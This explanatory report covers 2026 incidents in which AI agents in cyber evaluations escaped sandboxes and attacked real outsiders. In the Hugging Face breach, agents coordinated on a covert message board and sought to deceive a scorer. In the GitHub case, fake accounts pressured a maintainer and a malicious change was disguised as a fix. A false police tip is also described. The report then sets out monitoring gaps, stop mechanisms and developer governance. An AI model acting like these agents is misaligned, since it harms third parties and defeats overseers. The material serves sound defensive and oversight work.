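A few transcripts can't show how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In the hacking exercise, the only solution was outside the permitted scope, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as publishing a malicious package or deceiving a person. They also gave models ordinary coding tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox.

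| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an outlier than typical of Anthropic's earlier models. The coding tasks give clearer evidence of progress.

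The absolute rates are hard to interpret. An AI auditor ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. And whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had written, correctly, that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. This is awkward for evaluators, because the safest tests are those in which nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study from AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to count such misconduct as important evidence anyway, partly because some models claim to be in a simulation even during real use.

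Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, whose models misbehaved. The company has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff and may publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. METR's report of 5 November covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It does not settle the diagnosis, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the investigation of the hacking incidents is separate. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

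### Would a sealed sandbox or a better model have prevented the incidents?

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environment had been offline, as both companies intended. This is almost certainly right, since the models used connections that people had left open. Finding those connections would have taken some care. Opus 4.7's machine had direct internet access, which an engineer could have discovered by trying to load an outside page. But the research model went through other machines in the exercise, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task, so a quick check from the model's own machine could have missed both routes.

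A sealed sandbox would not have changed the models. Mythos 5 would still have been ready to attack outsiders the next time it had a connection, which AISI deliberately gave it that July.

Suppose the connection had been open, but each model had stopped at the first good evidence that its surroundings were real. Mythos 5 came close to stopping at its 82nd action, when it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It published the package about 1,300 actions later, so stopping at the 82nd would have prevented all the harm. The research model also considered whether its surroundings were real well before its first break-in. About 20 actions before it began downloading users' email addresses, Opus 4.7 noted that it had found a real website, so stopping then would have prevented most of the damage.

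For the early Opus 4.6, a working command to end the run might have been enough. Researchers tested this idea on the research model by giving it a way to end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, it took the exit within four turns of losing its target. Some apparent recklessness may therefore disappear if the harness lets a model give up.

Either change would have prevented most of the harm, but evaluators can insist only on the change to the network, because an engineer can check it before the test starts. Nobody can yet confirm in advance that a new model will stop, and finding out how it behaves is often the reason for testing it. AISI (2026) likewise holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Outside testing, many useful agents need the internet to do their work, so their operators depend more on the model's judgement.

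The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that this was a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one partner had built all four exercises. That explains how the models got out, but not why Mythos 5 did much the same thing in a different organisation's test.

### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because its researchers wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and because the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, again without the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

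In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by the intended route and noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, where developers share code. It mistook an unrelated project there for part of the exercise, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the model replaced it with a new variant and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. One agent also left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

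The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI admits that several cases only narrowly avoided harm, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, included unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's first review found six such runs in 141,006, or one in 23,500. The exercises were too different for a fair comparison, and the first review covered many models. Still, the gap suggests that the first review's count was low in large part because models seldom had both an open connection and a reason to use it.

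The causes AISI lists include mistakes by both kinds of specialist. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this error. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In effect, AISI was relying on that training as an access control. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

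Both organisations later replayed the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. According to Infobae, the rate for Mythos 5 fell to 13% when researchers edited its notes to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real.

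Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 when it was about to submit the malicious code, and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, if asked, the model said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said doing so would hurt real people.

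Warnings worked best when they came before Mythos 5 had begun to carry out its plan. Later warnings changed what it said far more than what it did. It would have given many of the right answers in an interview, so alignment researchers can't rely on asking a model about a situation to learn how it will act in that situation.

A sealed sandbox would have prevented this incident too, but the tests would have lost the realism that AISI wanted. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests instead. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them, and was resuming most of its work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) credits the support of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so security specialists were directly involved in the changes.

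### Rules for outside evaluators

On 31 August, Anthropic set out what it now asks of any organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. An evaluator could follow the rules in this order:

1. Build a hardened sandbox with no outside connection except to the model itself, keep the access keys outside it, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic and Irregular had both assumed that their environment was closed.
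2. If the test needs the internet, work out with Anthropic whether anyone can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised the alarm on the fourth day of the agents' misconduct.
3. Ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, without internet access and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. OpenAI's escape had shown that a closed sandbox may contain a flaw nobody knows about.
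4. Confirm that the challenge has a solution. The research model's target had shut down, the early Opus 4.6 had cut itself off from its own, and some of AISI's prompts made the task look impossible.
5. State in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid order even if somebody has left a connection open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as a simulation.
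6. Run a monitor over the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic that knows the scope, alerts a person and ends any run that leaves it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Security engineers should build the sandbox, test its connections and supervise the escape attempt. The researchers who designed the challenge must confirm that it can be solved and write down its scope. Monitoring requires both groups, because an engineer can block an unexpected connection but may not be able to tell a clever solution from an attack on someone outside the test.

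The rules leave some gaps. A challenge that is solvable when the test begins may become unsolvable partway through, as happened with the research model, so evaluators should keep checking during the run that it can be solved. They should also give the model a working way to stop. A scope written into the prompt is only an instruction. The replays suggest that it will help most if the model reads it early, and that the model may stop following it during a 30-hour run.

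Evaluators also need good records, because they may discover a fault long after the test. Irregular told customers that the same issue in one exercise had caused their incidents. OpenAI was one of those customers, and its model had also attacked a real site that shared a name with a fictional target. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that finds such an error months later could tell each customer which of that customer's runs were affected. To do so, the evaluator would need to have recorded the configuration of every run.

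*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, adds two measures familiar to security teams. Testers should give agents short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly, and should rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, including chief information security officers.

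## Noticing that something is wrong and stopping it

An emergency shutdown is useful only if somebody notices a problem and decides to use it. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The agents carried on after the first two, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after the third. This happened partly because security staff and alignment researchers watch different things, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have had all the information.

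### What each profession watches

Security monitoring relies on records that computers produce as they run, such as which machine contacted which, who logged in, and what changed on a system. Software searches these records for known signs of an attack, or for anything unusual, and alerts whoever is on call. That person decides whether the alert is serious.

Alignment monitoring relies on the model's transcript, which contains its actions and usually its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Agents write far more than people can read, so the monitor is normally another model, which looks for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around a restriction.

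Security monitoring tends to miss an agent that misuses legitimate access. In May, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran so they could install software packages, although OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation. The agents used credentials OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw, so security tools had no break-in to detect. The first agent to post a note had considered in its reasoning whether it could communicate this way, and a monitor reading that reasoning could have flagged it.

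Hacking tests also make security tools harder to use. An agent doing its assigned task scans networks and attacks machines, so its behaviour looks much like an intruder's.

Alignment monitoring also misses a thief who steals an agent's credentials and uses them from another computer, because there is no chain of thought to read. It covers only the runs that somebody has connected it to, and it depends on the model writing down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

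The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki accepts that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. OpenAI has also found that this kind of oversight can make a model hide its intent. The danger is probably greatest when training uses the monitor's findings, which is why Anthropic had to adapt its monitor for escape attempts.

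Both kinds of monitoring produce false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million runs a day, ten of which involve serious misconduct. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, staff will receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them will be real. A second, slower check that removed 99% of the false alarms and a tenth of the real alerts would leave about 18, eight of them real. OpenAI's new system has a second stage of this kind, in which an automated investigator examines anything the classifiers find suspicious and can page the safety, security and research teams.

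### From the first notes to the breach

The first signs appeared in training, before the hacking tests that led to the breach. Some tasks depended on files that the agents couldn't access, and the agents looked for other ways to get them. By 26 May they had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using each other's notes.

Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several instances of disallowed internet access. The team therefore knew that agents could communicate and could get past the limits on internet access, the two facts that mattered most in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company did not yet understand what these facts meant for containment and alignment. The researchers in charge of the training could presumably have stopped it, but they seem to have had no rule requiring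 them to report this kind of discovery to the people responsible for security incidents.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

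OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have thought that scanning was normal in a hacking test. They apparently did not know that the agents had administrator control, since responders reported evidence of that only on 5 July. They would also have needed someone who knew the test well to tell them that agents on separate tasks were not supposed to cooperate. Someone could have stopped the run that day, although OpenAI doesn't identify who had the final authority.

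This was probably the best chance to prevent the breach. The alert worked, and staff investigated promptly and correctly identified where the activity came from. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the decision among several cases in which OpenAI missed a warning or failed to act on it. Better detection would have helped only if it had also changed how staff judged what they found.

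The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator access and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. They then rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board.

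This was a competent response to a compromised server. But the leaders responsible for it didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, even though other responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. The leaders fixed the flaw they had found but did not change the models, which had learned to look for such flaws, or the tasks that gave the models a reason to look. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, even though those leaders had the strongest grounds so far for keeping them off.

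Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), by a different route through Artifactory, and had a new message board that afternoon. An alignment researcher involved in the 5 July response might have predicted this, because closing one route doesn't remove a model's tendency to look for others, and the agents still had the same tasks.

### The breach, and how OpenAI found out

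For the next eleven days, apparently nobody at OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The company already monitored models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

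The agents wrote openly about their conduct. One noted that they were attacking a third party with a leaked credential, which was arguably unauthorised. Another held back because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. When a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. A monitor could have picked up any of these remarks.

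Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried.

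On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the following day.

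OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they would probably do worse against a new kind of misconduct. The estimate also doesn't cover how staff would have responded to the alert, and on 27 June staff had received an alert and let the run continue.

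### The tasks nobody had solved

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of these tasks may be impossible, as ExploitGym had suggested, though repeated failure doesn't prove it. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and the longer agents reasoned, the more likely they were to join the message board. Because agents rarely gave up, those with a hard task and a large reasoning allowance had both a reason to look for another route and the time to find one.

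The people running the evaluation could have noticed the unsolved tasks from the test results alone. They could have removed those tasks or given the agents a way to report that a task looked impossible. A security analyst would have had no particular reason to look at test scores.

Reading the agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the breach. OpenAI (2026) first reported that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR and another outside organisation, Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts for OpenAI. According to Forlini, they found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task. The agents worried that the automated scorer would reject these answers because they had cheated, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

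OpenAI's August account largely agrees, and adds that the agents were mistaken about the scorer. They had read about a public version that checks how a model found its answer. OpenAI's own version didn't check this, so the attack didn't help the agents' scores.

METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents that used the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. Server records could show what those 700 agents took, but not why. The reason matters for prevention because an evaluator who thought the agents only wanted answers might just hide the answers better, and the agents would still have wanted to deceive the scorer.

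### Different lessons and a shared response

OpenAI's technical report draws separate lessons for security and alignment, with very little overlap. The security lesson is that an organisation can no longer assume a sophisticated attacker works at human speed, because many agents can search for flaws at once and share what they find. OpenAI therefore wants several independent controls for each security goal and its own models to test those controls continually, because a small change to a system can open a gap that nobody notices.

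The difficult part of combining controls is making their failures independent. If two controls each fail once in 100 attacks and their failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000. In July, the agents used Artifactory both to communicate and to reach the internet, so two restrictions that looked separate had the same weak point.

For alignment, OpenAI identified four patterns: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It is changing how it grades training tasks so that a model can earn a reward for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also creating exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their task even after they find a credential that would let them go beyond it.

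OpenAI's incident response now combines the two sets of lessons. The company acknowledges that agents' behaviour may not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that a response may need people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training that shape much of a model's behaviour). It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and the teams that must respond. It will also specify who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

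Such a procedure would have required the team that saw the message board in May to report it, and the on-call staff on 27 June to involve people who understood the agents' behaviour. The restart on 7 July would also have needed approval, ideally from someone who had been told about the message board.

OpenAI's reasoning monitors now page both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default when responders are unsure, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule depends on the alert being graded correctly, and a network scan during a hacking test might still not look severe.

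### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI also found it hard to stop everything once it had decided to. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. In November the company introduced a central system for stopping models, described in its *Control Room*.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

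1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to withdraw the permission, and the engine refuses any further requests.

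The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI put the stop in the inference engine because researchers write many different kinds of jobs and keep changing them, so it couldn't rely on each job's own code. Like OpenClaw's stop phrase, it has the advantage of working without the agent's cooperation.

If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request, so an attacker who disabled it would stop the models instead of freeing them. But a fault in this one service can also halt all the research that depends on it.

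Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of a job may keep running after it loses permission. In July the agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers and created administrator accounts at OpenAI. Cutting off their output would have stopped them from issuing new commands, but security staff would still have had to remove the programs and accounts and replace the stolen credentials.

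The 35 seconds also begin only when someone, or some monitoring system, has decided to stop the job. The full delay is

T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃,

where t₁ is the time needed to detect the problem, t₂ the time to decide what to do, and t₃ the time to halt the job. In July, more than eleven and a half days passed between the agents' renewed access to the internet and the moment responders began stopping runs. All but five and a half hours of that was t₁.

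OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and gives them 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If everyone keeps to these limits, a severe alert leads to a stop in about an hour. Stopping the agents that quickly would have prevented much of the damage at Hugging Face, where they took nearly 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. But an hour would not always be fast enough. On 11 July, secret credentials were on the message board for other agents to use 26 minutes after Hugging Face's systems first disclosed them to an agent.

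Automatic action can remove most of that delay. During tests, Anthropic uses a classifier to check for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI's monitors can also trigger a stop automatically. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, one of them detected a research model that had contacted an outside chatbot during training in September.

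Automatic stops make most sense in tests, where a false alarm does little harm because researchers can usually run the test again, and for actions an agent should never take, such as trying to leave its sandbox. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often it uses Control Room or how many stops were mistakes. It has agreed to let outside evaluators assess its monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

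### When misbehaviour becomes a reportable incident

A break-in at another company is clearly a security incident, whether a person or a model carried it out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less obvious cases, in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins during its hacking tests and described their impact as minimal. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

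On 18 July, in a case involving the Philadelphia police, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

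Both kinds of monitoring would probably have missed this. The model filled in a public form without logging in or exploiting anything, so its traffic would have looked like any other visitor's. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone, so a monitor that looked for deceptive intent might have missed it too.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions in one evaluation ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Better instructions might not have been enough. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but still submitted forms several times, because it expected another confirmation page. Code that blocked submissions to real websites would have prevented the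 submissions in both evaluations.

The table compares the main cases by whether the model got past an access control, the test a security team might apply first, and by how they affected people outside Anthropic.

| What the model did | Did it get past an access control? | Effect outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Used a flaw in a university's server to run commands and finish a calculation | Yes | Unauthorised use of the server |
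| Submitted a real government form after losing its practice copy | No | An agency received a form it should not have |
| Submitted the police tip | No | A false statement in the tip records |
| Used access tokens from public web pages to reach data that normally costs money | Arguably, since the sites gave the tokens to visitors | Use of data without payment |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool | Yes, but the limits were Anthropic's | Probably none |

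Unauthorised access is not a good test for what Anthropic should report. Under that test, Anthropic would have to tell the university but not the police, who found no unauthorised access to their systems but objected strongly to an AI system presenting an invented account as if it came from someone with knowledge of a killing. Intent is not a good test either, because an agency with a false record has the same problem whatever the model was trying to do.

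A better test is whether the model used or changed, without permission, something that belonged to an outsider. If it did, the developer should tell that person or organisation, and can decide later whether the cause was a security failure, an alignment failure or both. Every case in the table except the last would meet this test. So would an event at OpenAI on 26 May, when agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, and it is unclear whether anyone at the company knew about it at the time.

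The definition also affects how many incidents a company appears to have had. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. California's attorney general has since sued the company and counts 80 incidents of "loss of control", including the Hugging Face breach. The two figures may cover different periods as well as different kinds of event, so they aren't directly comparable.

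Anthropic discovered the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also ended the automated testing process responsible and added a check to future tests. The police called the delay "unacceptable". OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials, though its case was more urgent because someone might still have been using them.

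A bill passed in Illinois gives AI developers 72 hours to report critical safety failures, CPO Magazine reports. A false tip that a spam filter stopped would probably not count as critical. If the same deadline had applied, counting from the day of discovery, Anthropic would have had until 1 October to report the tip. The police would have heard six days sooner, but Anthropic would still have taken ten weeks to find it.

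## Who decides inside an AI developer

OpenAI has not said who could have overruled its on-call staff on 27 June, when they advised letting the hacking test continue. Developers publish more about who may release a model, mostly in frontier safety frameworks. In these frameworks, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and which protections it will have in place before it goes further. METR proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists policies from twelve developers.

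### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a release decision passes through several hands. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describe the process:

1. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability, and a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well they work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy.
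3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The advisory group can't stop a release by itself, because leadership can reject its advice. The board can stop one, because the framework's governance appendix lets it reverse a decision. An October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general also lets the committee halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

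The thresholds determine how early the framework applies. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model in development reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also has to protect against the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model to be rated Critical in September 2026, because of its hacking ability.

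It is harder to tell who does the work below the board and the chief executive. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 and that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who denied this and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts may be compatible if the specialists moved to different teams but kept a common manager.

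Amelia Glaese probably holds the new joint post. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* describes Glaese as a vice president overseeing safety work, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives Glaese's title as Vice President of Research. If so, Jain would report to Glaese, but this is an inference from job titles.

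Security appears to have its own line of management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists the chief information security officer separately from the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness. All three can propose changes to the document, but that doesn't give any of them the power to stop a release.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap divides the work into four areas. Security protects the models from theft, sabotage and manipulation. Safeguards prevents dangerous use of them by customers and inside the company. Alignment tries to ensure that the models don't cause harm of their own accord, and policy develops proposals for governments. Anthropic writes that many of its goals need people to coordinate across reporting lines, and that it publishes the goals partly to push them to do so. The areas therefore probably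 answer at least partly to different managers.

One of Anthropic's goals involves both alignment research and security engineering. The company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

Security goals are also easier to define and mark as complete than alignment goals. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic added data-centre security to its list of goals and retired its alignment goal, which had included an extra check of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and Anthropic is still considering which goals would help alignment most. Alignment work continues, but managers who rely on targets with deadlines may find it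 easier to hold a security team to account than an alignment team.

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together on releases. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. According to its Transparency Hub, it now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which includes its decisions on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. The reports go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees can elect directors and, over time, a majority of the board. They probably influence any particular release indirectly, by choosing directors who could stop it.

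Google DeepMind and Meta name fewer individuals. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns the review of risky models to corporate councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, refers only to senior decision-makers, but it says they must hold back a model they rate high-risk until they have reduced the risk, and stop developing one they rate critical. Summer Yue's post as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs suggests that the people who build Meta's models are also responsible for alignment, but it doesn't show who could overrule them.

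### What the law asks a developer to show

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as carrying "systemic risk". A developer can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and keeping its commitments. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

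One commitment in the Code requires the developer to assign four roles in managing systemic risk: overseeing the work, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For the support role, the Code generally expects an executive who isn't responsible for research or product development. If Glaese does run both research and safety, OpenAI would need somebody else for that role, such as its chief compliance officer.

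The Code's security commitment requires a developer to decide which attackers, including insiders, it must be able to withstand, and to protect its models against them throughout the models' life. In OpenAI's framework, the measures against insiders include screening staff and running models in sandboxes with restricted outbound traffic. A model that tries to escape its sandbox is therefore partly the security team's responsibility, whatever role its training played in the attempt.

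California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The table compares the main requirements of both with what OpenAI has published.

| Requirement | What the developer must show | OpenAI's published answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, responsibility | Named roles for managing systemic risk, with adequate resources | OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying, and its board oversees the risk |
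| EU Code, security | Which attackers it plans for, and protections that match | Encrypted weights, approval by more than one person for access, screening of staff, outside tests |
| SB 53, governance | Internal practices that ensure it follows its framework | OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying, with continuing legal reviews and an assessment at least once a year |
| SB 53, security | How it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders | The same controls as for the EU |
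| SB 53, incidents | A way to identify critical safety incidents, and a report to the state within 15 days of discovering one | A response plan for AI safety incidents and a separate one for cybersecurity |

When OpenAI describes who is responsible, it tends to name companies and boards rather than people. The Irish board could presumably keep a model out of Europe, but it seems unlikely to halt a training run in the United States. For more detail on release decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy, which can go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents: a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers SB 53 and other regulations, and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

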